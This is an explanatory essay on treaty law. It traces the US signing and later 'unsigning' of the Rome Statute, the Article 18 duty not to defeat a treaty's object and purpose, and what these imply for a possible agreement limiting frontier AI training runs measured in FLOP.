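# Unsigning a Treaty: The United States, the Rome Statute and Agreements on Frontier AI

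## How a state comes to be bound by a treaty

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which tries people accused of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The United States signed it in December 2000. In May 2002, under a new president, it told the United Nations that it would not become a party, which commentators called "unsigning". A state could likewise help to write an agreement on advanced AI, and even sign it, then decline to join. How much that would matter depends partly on what a signature commits a state to, which is fairly little.

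A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether it is called a convention, covenant, protocol or statute. States set out most of the rules for making and leaving treaties in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and those rules are based on consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state agrees, though a rule that begins in a treaty can separately come to bind outside states as custom. Whether a state is bound by the treaty itself therefore depends on which acts count as agreeing.

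### One treaty, stage by stage

A treaty begins with negotiation. Each government gives its delegates a document called full powers, which authorises them to act for the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not need one. States had no obligations under the Rome Statute while their delegates were drafting it, and helping to draft a treaty does not oblige a state to sign it.

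Adoption fixes the treaty's wording. By default, an international conference adopts a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. The conference in Rome adopted the Statute on 17 July 1998. Voting in favour does not commit a state to the treaty's substance. Only the procedural clauses apply from adoption, such as those on how states may join and how many must do so before the treaty takes effect, because states need them to bring the treaty into force.

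The state then signs the treaty. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps the records of several nuclear treaties, signing a treaty that is subject to ratification expresses a willingness to continue with the process. The state becomes a signatory and may later ratify. In the meantime, it has a good-faith duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, known as the interim obligation. Lawyers dispute how far this duty extends. On the usual view, a signatory is not bound by the treaty's main duties, which for the Rome Statute include cooperating with the court's investigations and surrendering suspects at its request.

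Ratification commits the state to the treaty. The government sends a formal instrument to the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, which for the Rome Statute is the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can usually commit itself in one step, by accession. If the treaty has not yet entered into force, a state that ratifies has consented to be bound but does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms. Until then, like a state that has only signed, it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, unless entry into force is unduly delayed.

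States that have ratified a treaty become parties when it enters into force. The Rome Statute needed sixty ratifications and entered into force on 1 July 2002, almost four years after its adoption. From then on, its parties had to perform it in good faith and could not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Negotiators who cannot wait years may agree on provisional application, under which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. A state can normally stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

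Only a party to a treaty needs to withdraw from it. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that ratifies a treaty also accepts any exit conditions in its text. If the state tries to leave without meeting those conditions, it remains a party and may be in breach.

A state that withdraws from the Rome Statute remains bound for a year after it gives notice. Three West African governments, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, announced in September 2025 that they were leaving and denounced the court as "a tool of neocolonial repression", according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). The announcement had no legal effect. They notified the Secretary-General only in June 2026, according to the dates in Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026), so they keep all their obligations to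 the court until June 2027. Even after that, the withdrawal clause, which Open Casebook reprints, requires a former party to pay its accrued debts and keep cooperating in investigations that began before its withdrawal took effect. Some governments reverse their decision to leave, as Hungary had done by the time of Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026).

A treaty with no exit clause is harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the attempt, on different legal grounds,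 as Helfer recounts.

Lawyers still argue about which kinds of treaty imply a right to leave. Humphrey Waldock, who reported on the question to the International Law Commission (the UN body that prepared the Vienna Convention), listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. His list divided the Commission and does not appear in the final text. Still, a limit on AI training somewhat resembles disarmament, so its drafters would do well to include an exit clause.

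### Why signature stopped being enough

When monarchs ruled Europe, signing a treaty normally committed the state to it. Bradley (2007) explains in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* that a king could commit his country on his own, so an envoy acting for him could too, provided the envoy had the authority. "Ratification" meant checking that authority, and the monarch had no proper ground for refusing to ratify if the envoy had followed his instructions.

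The American and French revolutions broke the link. Both countries began adding a clause to their negotiators' full powers that reserved ratification for later. In 1819 John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, had to explain to the Spanish minister that the American constitution did not allow any envoy unlimited powers. The United States kept repeating the point during the nineteenth century, and European governments eventually stopped protesting.

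The Americans started out closer to the old view. According to *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, states still generally regarded ratification as obligatory when the framers wrote the Constitution. The Senate would therefore have to give its views during negotiations, which seemed feasible with only 26 senators. But when George Washington went to the Senate in August 1789 to consult it about treaties with the Southern Indians, observers reported that he came away vowing never to do so in person again. Presidents began submitting finished treaties instead. A Senate that sees a treaty only when it is complete needs the power to refuse it, so the United States had to abandon the supposed duty to ratify.

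From about the middle of the nineteenth century, other states also adopted constitutions that required legislative approval of treaties. The legal scholar Edward Swaine writes in *International Foreign Relations Law* that this changed ratification from a sovereign's formality into something like a vote on the treaty's merits.

Under international law, however, whether a state is bound depends mainly on what its executive does abroad. A government that ratifies a treaty in breach of its own constitution usually still binds the state. The exception, in Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, covers only a manifest breach of a rule of fundamental importance. Nigeria invoked this exception against Cameroon, arguing that its constitution had required its Supreme Military Council to approve a declaration between the two countries. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002, partly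 because other states may presume that a head of state has the power to act.

Under Article 12, a signature alone still binds a state if the treaty provides for this or the negotiators agree to it. The drafters of an AI agreement could choose that rule, though a government that needs its legislature's approval could hardly accept it.

### The American route

Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if at least two thirds of the senators present consent. The president's negotiators settle the text, and the president or a delegate signs it. The president then usually sends the treaty to the Senate, sometimes after a long delay. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee studies it and proposes a resolution, with or without conditions, and the full Senate votes on that resolution. A successful vote gives the Senate's consent but does not ratify the treaty, although people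 often say that the Senate ratifies treaties. The treaty then goes back to the president, who can ratify it by signing an instrument of ratification or decide not to.

A two-thirds majority is hard to reach. The Versailles Treaty, which ended the First World War with Germany, failed in March 1920 with 49 senators in favour and 35 against, seven votes short. The Senate rarely votes a treaty down, because a president who expects to lose tends not to submit it, or the committee does not act on it. A treaty can stay on the committee's calendar indefinitely. The United States signed a protocol against the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

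Bradley cites a compilation of more than 400 treaties that the United States signed between 1776 and 1976 and did not ratify. Some went unratified because a new president took office. He adds that a president may sign a treaty without being committed to ratifying it, perhaps to keep a place in later negotiations or for the symbolism. Other governments therefore have good reason to treat an American signature as little more than evidence of what one administration wants.

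According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), treaties in the constitutional sense, which require the Senate's advice and consent, have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president does not submit it to the Senate, and it often takes effect on signature. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, though a government that breaks one may face moral or political consequences.

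The Vienna Convention is itself one of the treaties awaiting the Senate's consent. The United States signed it on 24 April 1970, and Richard Nixon asked the Senate for consent in 1971. He told the Senate, in a message reproduced by The American Presidency Project, that a conference of 110 nations had completed the convention after years of preparation by the International Law Commission. It entered into force in January 1980, and the United Nations treaty record lists 119 parties.

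American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat much of the Convention as a statement of customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation and that bind them even without a treaty. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) notes some dissent, and Stephen Rademaker told the Foreign Relations Committee in 2016 that, in the Senate's opinion, the Convention departs from custom in important respects. This matters for the Rome Statute because the interim obligation can bind the United States only as custom. State Department officials called that obligation customary law in 1971, and Secretary of State Colin Powell reaffirmed the view in 2001.

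### Training runs and FLOP

An AI agreement would pass through the same stages. One activity it might limit is the frontier training run, the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and computers do this almost entirely by multiplying and adding. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), so the total number of FLOP is a fair measure of a run's size. This total can be estimated from the hardware. For example, 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in ninety days. Regulators can then set a compute threshold, above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring of it or not carry it out. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose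 model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission.

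## What the United States did with the Rome Statute

### Drafting the Statute and voting against it

The United States supported an international criminal court for years before it opposed the one created by the Rome Statute. In 1988 Congress encouraged the president to discuss such a court with other governments, and in 1990 it added that any court should respect due process and national sovereignty. *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court* (Elsea, 2002), a report for Congress, cites both laws and describes the United States as a major participant in the 1998 Rome conference.

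American delegates got part of what they wanted at Rome. The Statute makes the court leave a case to national courts unless they are unwilling or unable to deal with it, a limit President Bill Clinton later said his delegation had worked hard for. The delegates also wanted the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to decide which cases the court could take. Most delegations refused because they expected the Council's permanent members to steer prosecutions by their own interests. In the final text, the prosecutor can open an investigation without the Council if a panel of judges agrees.

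The Americans also objected that the court could try nationals of a state that had not joined if the alleged crime took place on the territory of a member state. David Scheffer, the chief American negotiator, told Congress that this was contrary to the most fundamental principles of treaty law. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, later used the remark against President Clinton in a statement that the U.S. State Department reproduced in *Helms Opposes Clinton's Approval of the ICC Treaty* (2001).

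The conference adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against. The conservative jurist Robert Bork wrote of cheers and "rhythmic stomping" when the Americans lost (Jorgensen, 2019, *Bush 43 Administration, 2000–2004*).

The conference left the detailed definitions of the crimes and the rules of procedure to a Preparatory Commission in New York, where American negotiators worked for two years after the vote. Grossman (2002) said in *American Foreign Policy and the International Criminal Court*, a speech he gave as an under secretary of state, that they took a leading role in drafting both documents. The other governments kept what they had drafted when the United States left.

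### Signature on the last possible day

The Statute was open for signature until 31 December 2000. After that, a state could no longer sign without ratifying and could join only by accession (Human Rights Watch, 2000). Clinton had three weeks left in office when the deadline arrived. Scheffer signed for the United States that day, as did representatives of Iran and Israel, according to the United Nations depositary's list of signatures and ratifications, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*.

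The president explained his decision the same day in *Statement on the Rome Treaty on the International Criminal Court* (Clinton, 2000). He wanted to reaffirm American support for bringing war criminals to justice, but his main practical reason for signing was to influence the court as it developed. "Without signature," he argued, "we will not" have that influence. This was an overstatement, because in the same statement he praised American negotiators for making the definitions of crimes more precise since the Rome conference, work they did before the United States signed. A signature could at most have made other governments more willing to listen.

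Clinton also wrote that the treaty had "significant flaws", chiefly its reach over the personnel of states that had not ratified it. He would not send it to the Senate, and advised his successor not to, "until our fundamental concerns are satisfied". Opponents of the court tended to leave out this condition when they cited him. Colin Powell, the next Secretary of State, said that Clinton had told the world he had no intention of sending the treaty up for ratification. Clinton had in fact left open the possibility that the United States would join later, once it had watched the court at work.

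Human Rights Watch welcomed the signature and said it placed no obligations on the incoming administration of George W. Bush. That statement overlooked the interim obligation that comes with signing. Helms, who thought the signature mattered more, called it a lame-duck president's attempt to tie his successor's hands and promised that "this decision will not stand."

### The proposal to unsign

Four days after the signature, the Washington Post published "Unsign That Treaty", an article by John Bolton. Bolton, a former assistant secretary of state, was then at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In the article, he set out most of what the government would do sixteen months later. The Congressional Record for 10 September 2001 reprints it.

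Bolton thought the court was wrong in its conception, so influence from inside could not repair it. He also suspected a tactical motive for the signing. Helms and others had introduced the American Servicemembers' Protection Act to stop the government from cooperating with the court. Bolton predicted that the court's supporters would say the bill violated Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the source of the interim obligation. He had in mind the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States had signed. After the Senate rejected that treaty, the Clinton administration cited Article 18 to justify continuing a moratorium on underground nuclear tests.

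Bolton answered first that Article 18 could not sensibly apply to a government with separated powers, and that the United States had never ratified the Vienna Convention anyway. His second answer was that the new president could simply announce that he was unsigning the Statute, since one president had signed it on his own authority and another could undo the signature the same way. Bolton hoped that this would make it possible to unsign numerous other treaties too.

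The second answer made the first unnecessary, and it suited people who disagreed about the law, including Powell. At his confirmation hearing in January 2001, he accepted that by signing "you sort of bind yourself" not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and said that the administration had no plans to seek ratification. Jorgensen relates that Helms joked that they would send somebody to strike out the ambassador's signature, but did not dispute the obligation.

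The United States then remained a signatory for sixteen months, but Congress did not act as though the signature restrained it. On 10 September 2001 Senator Larry Craig proposed barring money in an appropriations bill from being spent on any cooperation with the court or its Preparatory Commission, and a ban of this kind became law that November. In a Senate debate that autumn, Helms said that the administration strongly favoured a version of the Servicemembers' Protection Act. Clinton's plan to gain influence was therefore barely tested. Grossman later said that the hoped-for influence had not materialised, but by then Congress had barred spending the bill's money on the commission, where the United States might have exercised that influence.

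On 11 April 2002 the number of ratifications passed sixty, so the court would come into existence on 1 July. Bush now had to decide what to do about the signature. According to Jorgensen, the State Department opposed unsigning, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, pressed for it and the president agreed. Bolton, by then an under secretary of state, signed the letter. He later called it "the happiest moment of my government service".

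### The letter of 6 May 2002

The letter to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, which the State Department released as *International Criminal Court* (Bolton, 2002), is three sentences long.

In the first sentence of his letter, Bolton told Annan that "the United States does not intend to become a party to the treaty". He took this almost word for word from Article 18, under which a signatory's interim obligation lasts until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. He did not cite the article, give reasons for the decision, use the word "unsign" or say that the United States was withdrawing its signature.

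In the second sentence, which begins with "Accordingly", the United States declares that it has "no legal obligations arising from its signature". On this reading, the statement of intention alone releases the United States from those obligations. Other governments do not have to accept the release, and it does not require the year's notice that a party must give to withdraw. The release covers only obligations that came from signing the Statute, and the United States remained a party to most of the treaties from which the Statute takes its definitions of crimes, as Elsea points out.

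Bolton wrote that the United States "has" no obligations, not that it no longer had any. The day before, Powell had said on television that the country would be "no longer bound", which implies that the signature had bound it until then. Bolton's wording is compatible with both that view and his own, which was that Article 18 had never applied. The legal scholar Curtis Bradley noted the ambiguity within days in *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty* (Bradley, 2002), writing that the letter might reflect an acceptance of Article 18 or merely an abundance of caution.

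In the last sentence, Bolton asked the depositary to show the American intention in its status lists, but he did not ask it to delete the signature.

### How officials explained it

Powell announced the decision on ABC News on 5 May, and the transcript appears in the U.S. State Department's *Powell Remarks on International Criminal Court* (2002). He reasoned that since the United States had serious problems with the court and would not ratify the treaty, it was appropriate to say so and be free of any duty toward the treaty's purpose. He mainly objected that a court answerable to nobody could second-guess the United States after the country had tried one of its own people.

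Grossman gave the fullest account on 6 May, at a think tank in Washington. He objected to an unchecked prosecutor, the Security Council's loss of control, the court's claim to jurisdiction over citizens of states that had not joined, and the risk of political prosecutions. He called the notice a "rare but not unprecedented act" and said that it was consistent with the Vienna Convention and that the president wanted to avoid "unwarranted expectations of U.S. involvement in the Court". He also promised to respect the decisions of states that had joined, and asked them to respect the American decision.

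Dawn's *US abandons Criminal Court treaty* (2002) reports that Pierre-Richard Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes issues, said unsigning released the United States from its commitment not to defeat the treaty's object or purpose. According to *United States Formally Renounces International Criminal Court* (Kellerhals, 2002), he told foreign journalists that the government wanted "flexibility to protect our interests" and to pursue alternatives to the court. Prosper also defended the American delegates to the negotiations, who in his view had only improved a flawed document, though they had not obtained the safeguards they wanted.

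Rumsfeld went further than the letter, saying in a statement carried by the U.S. State Department's *Rumsfeld Says World Court Treaty Lacks Checks, Balances* (2002) that the notice "effectively reverses" the decision to become a signatory. He said he would regard any attempt to try Americans as illegitimate, and that mechanisms within the treaty might allow the United States to work with individual allies to prevent it. The notice itself could not prevent a trial, because the court's claim over Americans rested on where a crime took place, whether or not the United States was a signatory.

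### The depositary's footnote and the protests

According to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesman for the Secretary-General*, Annan's spokesman told reporters at noon that the Secretary-General would circulate the letter to the states concerned, as he would any other notice, and that its effect was "a matter for the parties to the Statute to decide". But when reporters pressed him, he called the action "unique and unprecedented" among treaties for which the Secretary-General was depositary. Later in the briefing he came close to giving a legal opinion on the question he had left to the parties, saying that by withdrawing their signature the Americans freed themselves from a signatory's obligations.

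The United Nations never replied formally to the letter. According to *U.S. Notification of Intent Not to Become a Party* (2002), a note in the American Society of International Law's journal, the United Nations recorded the American statement in a footnote to the date of signature. A 2024 copy of the list still shows that date, with a note number but without the square brackets that surround the dates for Burundi and the Philippines, which ratified the Statute and later withdrew. The United Nations still counts the United States among the 137 signatories. "Unsigning" is therefore a misleading name for what happened, and Elsea preferred "notification of intent not to ratify".

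The European Union responded on 14 May with "disappointment and regret" (Agence Europe, 2002). In a passage of the statement that Jorgensen quotes, the member states also worried about undesirable consequences for multilateral treaty-making and the rule of law. The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, responded more angrily in *US unsigning of ICC Treaty threatens grave consequences for international law* (2002), calling the notice "a victory for international lawlessness" and urging others to reject its legitimacy.

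It is hard to see what was unlawful about the decision. Bradley observed that the Rome Statute makes signature subject to ratification, and that Article 18 of the Vienna Convention plainly provides for a state announcing that it will not become a party. The critics had a better case on policy. Human Rights Watch called the decision "an empty gesture" that would not stop the court and would waste American influence over its early choices. In a letter to Bush, its director also warned that other governments might do the same with treaties that Washington cared about. Some signatories of the Rome Statute did later send similar notices.

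Bradley expected the notice to have two modest legal effects. If the United States refused a request for help from the court, nobody could say that the refusal breached a signatory's duty. And no party could argue that the United States, by signing, had given up its objection to trials of its citizens.

### Soldiers, aid and non-surrender agreements

Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act on 2 August 2002, less than three months after the notice. The Act restricts government support for the court and, as passed, cut military aid to many of the countries that had joined it. It also authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans and certain allied personnel whom the court detains, so opponents called it the "Hague Invasion Act". The Clinton administration had opposed an earlier version. The European Parliament said the Act went well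 beyond a state's right to stay out, because it could obstruct the court and penalise countries for supporting it.

The administration also used its seat on the Security Council to seek immunity for Americans. On 30 June 2002, the day before the court came into being, the United States vetoed an extension of the UN peacekeeping mission in Bosnia because the resolution did not grant that immunity. The Council then unanimously asked the court to defer for a year any case against peacekeepers from states that were not parties to the statute. It renewed the request in 2003. In 2004 the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and dropped the proposal.

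Rumsfeld's "mechanisms within the treaty" turned out to mean Article 98 of the Statute. Its second paragraph bars the court from asking a state to surrender a suspect if the surrender would breach certain agreements between that state and the country that sent the suspect. The provision is usually thought to have been meant for agreements about troops stationed abroad. American diplomats based a new kind of bilateral agreement on it, in which a government promised not to hand any American to the court without the consent of the United States.

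Israel and Romania were the first to sign. The European Commission called Romania's decision "a bad political signal", according to the Mail & Guardian's *European Union regrets US deal undermining ICC* (2002). On 30 September 2002 the EU adopted guiding principles for its members, which said that the American draft was inconsistent with the obligations of the court's parties. The EU would tolerate a narrower agreement, limited to people whom the United States had sent abroad in an official capacity. Prosper had asked for something close to this in May, when he said that the "primary concern" was service members and officials acting officially, as Crimes of War (2002) reported. But the agreements the United States proposed covered all its nationals.

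By mid-2003, 37 governments had signed agreements, though few had ratified them, according to Scoop's *EU Moves To Prevent U.S. Anti-ICC Pressure*. That July the administration suspended military aid to several dozen countries that had joined the court, had not signed an agreement and did not qualify for an exemption. By May 2005 about 100 governments had signed. American commanders complained that the pressure was causing them to lose contact with armed forces in Latin America, and Congress repealed the restrictions on military aid in stages between 2006 and 2008.

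After the notice of May 2002, American diplomats no longer had to argue that the non-surrender agreements were consistent with the interim obligation, a point lawyers can dispute. The United States could have used its veto and withheld aid without the notice, and Congress had already restricted cooperation while the country was still a signatory.

### Later presidents

The notice settled very little about how the United States would treat the court. The administration that sent it first showed this in March 2005, when the Security Council voted on whether to refer the atrocities in Darfur, a region of Sudan, to the court's prosecutor. Sudan was not a party, so the court could not act without a referral. The United States could have vetoed the resolution but abstained after securing an exemption for personnel from other non-parties serving in Sudan. The referral passed by eleven votes to none.

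Barack Obama's administration was friendlier to the court. It began attending meetings of the Statute's parties as an observer in 2009, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya to the court. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in an October 2010 speech that a concerted effort to frustrate the Statute's object and purpose was "explicitly not the policy of this administration". He repeated the point twice in November 2012.

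Trahan, in *U.S. Affirms that It Adheres to Rome Statute Signatory Obligations*, argues that Koh had orally negated the Bolton letter and that the United States again considered itself a signatory. She reports that Koh dismissed the letter as "graffiti" that needed no further action. Steve Groves disagreed in a comment under her article. He quoted Koh and pointed out that the remarks concerned policy. He added that Obama had not left any of the non-surrender agreements or sought to repeal the Servicemembers' Protection Act. Groves has the better reading of the speech, because a government can decline to undermine a treaty without accepting a legal duty not to. Trahan herself wanted the administration to send the United Nations a new note, but it never did, and the footnote remained.

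In 2018, when Bolton was national security adviser, Donald Trump's first administration cited the unsigning in a White House fact sheet about a possible investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. The administration also claimed that the Senate had "failed to ratify" the Statute, although no president had ever submitted it. It threatened more bilateral agreements, entry bans and financial sanctions if the investigation went ahead. The court's appeals judges authorised the investigation in March 2020. Trump signed an executive order permitting sanctions in June, and in September his administration imposed them on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues.

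Joe Biden revoked the order in April 2021 but maintained the American objection to the court's jurisdiction over non-parties. Two years later he told government agencies to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the court, even though Russia was not a party either. Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. By the end of that year his administration had sanctioned the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges.

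Neither Obama nor Biden withdrew the 2002 notice. If either had, opponents of the 2025 sanctions could have argued that the United States was attacking a court whose treaty it had signed. Trump could then have sent a new notice as short as the three-sentence letter of 2002.

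## The duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose

During the sixteen months in which the United States was a signatory of the Rome Statute, it had little more than an interim obligation with respect to the treaty. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". The article has two parts, which apply to states at different stages of joining a treaty.

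Limb (a) covers a state that has signed a treaty but still has to ratify it. The duty begins on signature and continues until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Limb (b) covers a state that has already consented to be bound, normally by ratifying, when the treaty is not yet in force. That state's duty ends when the treaty enters into force, because the state must then perform the whole treaty. It also ends if entry into force is "unduly delayed".

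Limb (a) has no such provision for delay, so a signatory can remain bound by the duty for longer than a state that has ratified. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty dates from 1996 and was still not in force when Rydberg (2024) examined the rule in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*. A state that ratified it in the 1990s could argue that the delay has released it from the duty, but a state that has only signed would have to make clear that it did not intend to join. Bradley considered in 2002 whether a long silence might be enough to show that intention, but the United States ratified the Genocide Convention about forty years after signing it, so silence is poor evidence of a government's intentions.

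The Convention does not define "object and purpose". Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven uses of the phrase in the Convention, and Jonas and Saunders, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty*, count eight. Courts usually look for a treaty's purpose in its title, preamble and opening articles. "Defeat" is harder to interpret because the word appears nowhere else in the Convention. Article 19 bars a state joining a treaty from attaching reservations "incompatible with" the treaty's object and purpose. Bradley suggests that an act must do more damage to "defeat" the object and purpose than to be "incompatible with" it.

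### Whether the duty is customary law

The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the interim obligation can bind it only as customary international law. Rydberg treats the obligation as settled custom, except for states that persistently objected to it. Swaine, in an article on the 2002 notice, writes that most international lawyers accept the obligation.

American officials have taken the same position for decades. In 1979 fourteen senators asked what obligations the United States would take on by signing the Law of the Sea Convention. Ambassador Elliot Richardson replied that signing would create none beyond the interim obligation, and that the Vienna Convention's provisions, including Article 18, mostly codified customary law. Bradley wrote in May 2002 that he knew of no express American acceptance of Article 18, but his 2007 article lists Richardson's answer along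 with the official statements of 1971 and 2001.

Several scholars whom Bradley cites are less sure. Ian Sinclair thought that Article 18 was probably, at least partly, new law. Anthony Aust thought it uncertain whether the rule was customary law and how far it extended. Their doubts have some force, because custom depends on what states do, and there is little state practice under this rule. But an American government could hardly rely on those doubts after its predecessors had affirmed the rule for thirty years.

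### How the drafters arrived at Article 18

In 1935 a research group at Harvard Law School published a draft code of treaty law. The group thought that a signatory was "under no duty to perform the obligations stipulated" until it ratified, but that good faith could sometimes require it not to make performance by any party "impossible or more difficult". Rydberg recounts the group's examples. In one, a state promises to cede territory to another state, then cedes part of it to a third while ratification is pending. In another, a state promises not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds fortifications there before it ratifies.

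The International Law Commission took up the subject after the Second World War and had four successive rapporteurs. The first, J. L. Brierly, considered the duty moral rather than legal and thought the evidence for it "too fragmentary and inconclusive" to justify codifying it, so the Commission initially left it out. Even Jesús Yepes of Colombia, the duty's leading supporter in that discussion, wanted to forbid only acts "calculated to make the ratification of the treaty impossible".

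Hersch Lauterpacht, a later rapporteur, turned it into a legal duty in 1953. He wanted to prohibit "action in bad faith deliberately aimed at depriving the other party" of benefits it legitimately hoped to get from the treaty and had given something for. He too used the example of a state that cedes territory but, before ratification, disposes of all the public property that would have passed to the new owner. Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, the last two rapporteurs, kept the duty in similar terms, and it became Article 15 of the Commission's final draft of 1966. Morvay (1967), in *The Obligation of a State not to Frustrate the Object*, described the article as an exception to the principle that only a treaty in force binds its parties.

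In most of these examples, one state spoils what it has promised to hand over as part of a bargain. Roberto Ago, an Italian member of the Commission, said in 1965 that his colleagues had been thinking mainly of bilateral treaties. Lawyers have since had to apply their rule to treaties with more than a hundred signatories, including some treaties that protect a state's own inhabitants and give other governments nothing tangible in return.

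### What counts as defeating a treaty

Under the broadest well-known view, a signatory must already respect the treaty's most important provisions. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued in 2003 that core obligations attach "upon signature of the treaty". Thomas Franck went further in 1996, telling the New York Times that a signatory must not act inconsistently with the agreement at all.

This view has clear moral appeal. Angola drew heavy criticism when it kept using landmines after signing the treaty that bans them, and it would be strange to tell the victims that Angola was within its rights because it had not yet completed the formality of ratification. Klabbers, in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, thinks such cases explain why lawyers rediscovered the interim obligation in the 1990s.

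The core-provisions test fits the law less well. If signature already bound a state to a treaty's core provisions, ratification would add little. States can also agree to apply provisions provisionally under Article 25 of the Convention, which they would hardly need to do if Article 18 had the same effect. Rydberg accepts that breaking a core provision could be serious enough to defeat the treaty, but she does not equate the treaty's purpose with its core provisions.

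Governments have sometimes stretched the duty as well. In 2010 the European Parliament asked for a two-week pause in the provisional application of an agreement on sending financial data to the United States. The Council of the EU replied that a pause was impossible, because the parties had signed the agreement and so could not defeat its purpose. Rydberg doubts this, because the Council's reasoning would prevent any state from ever ending a treaty's provisional application.

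Bradley reads the drafting history as support for a much narrower test. In his view, a signatory breaches the duty only if it substantially undermines the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. The clearest case is a signatory to a treaty on returning certain objects that destroys them before ratifying. He is less certain about a signatory that secretly builds up its arms before ratifying a treaty to cut them by a fixed percentage, so that it can make the cut and still be as well armed as before.

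Bradley's reading fits the word "defeat" better than the core-provisions test does, and it explains most of the drafters' examples. It explains the frontier fortifications less well. The signatory could demolish them after ratifying, so building them makes performance more difficult and expensive but not impossible. The Harvard group still counted building them as a breach. Either the expense is enough to undermine the treaty substantially, in which case Bradley's test covers more conduct than it appears to, or the group thought that a signatory should not do what it had promised to stop doing.

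The narrow test also places very few limits on states that sign human rights treaties. A government that mistreats its own people does not prevent other governments from treating theirs well, and it can always stop once it has ratified. Klabbers sees a paradox in this, because a state that detains people arbitrarily after signing a convention against arbitrary detention only strengthens the case for the convention. He concludes that a duty designed for bargains does not work for treaties that lay down general rules.

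Lauterpacht's definition depended on bad faith, but it is hard to prove what a government privately wanted. Klabbers therefore proposes a test of "manifest intent", which he considers relatively objective. A state would be in breach if its conduct made plain that it meant to undermine the treaty. This test suits treaties on human rights or disarmament better than one based on lost benefits. Its weakness is that governments usually have several motives, and a state can do great harm to a treaty while pursuing an unrelated aim.

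Courts have done little to settle the argument. According to Rydberg, no court has decided a case by strictly enforcing the interim obligation or found that a state had violated Article 18 itself. The nearest case is *Opel Austria*, which the European Community's Court of First Instance decided in 1997. The Community had imposed an import duty on gearboxes made by an Austrian company shortly before a free trade agreement with Austria and other countries took effect. This was a limb (b) case, since the Community had already consented to be bound. The court annulled the import duty, but it relied on the Community's own principle protecting traders' legitimate expectations, which it linked to good faith in international law. Traders have much less to rely on when a state has signed a treaty but not ratified it.

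### The tests applied to three American disputes

The table gives the likely result of each test in three disputes about what the United States or another signatory could do after signing. No tribunal ruled on the interim obligation in any of these disputes.

| Conduct after signature | Core provisions | Ability to comply or benefit | Bad faith or manifest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear test explosion | Breach | Probably no breach for a single test | Depends on the reason for testing |
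| Executing juvenile offenders | Breach, if the ban is a core provision | No breach | Probably no breach |
| A signatory's promise not to surrender Americans to the court | Breach | Arguable | Probably a breach |

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. At a press conference the next day, President Clinton said of the treaty that "it still binds us unless I go, in effect, and erase our name". His Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, wrote to assure some foreign ministers that the United States would respect its obligations as a signatory. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, replied that the vote had released the country from those obligations.

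Lott and the administration disagreed about whether the duty had ended. Clinton had the stronger argument, because under limb (a) the duty lasts until the state makes clear that it will not become a party, and his administration had told other governments that it would continue to act as a signatory. The treaty also stayed on the Senate's calendar, so a later Senate could have approved it. But even if the duty survived the vote, it might not have prohibited a test.

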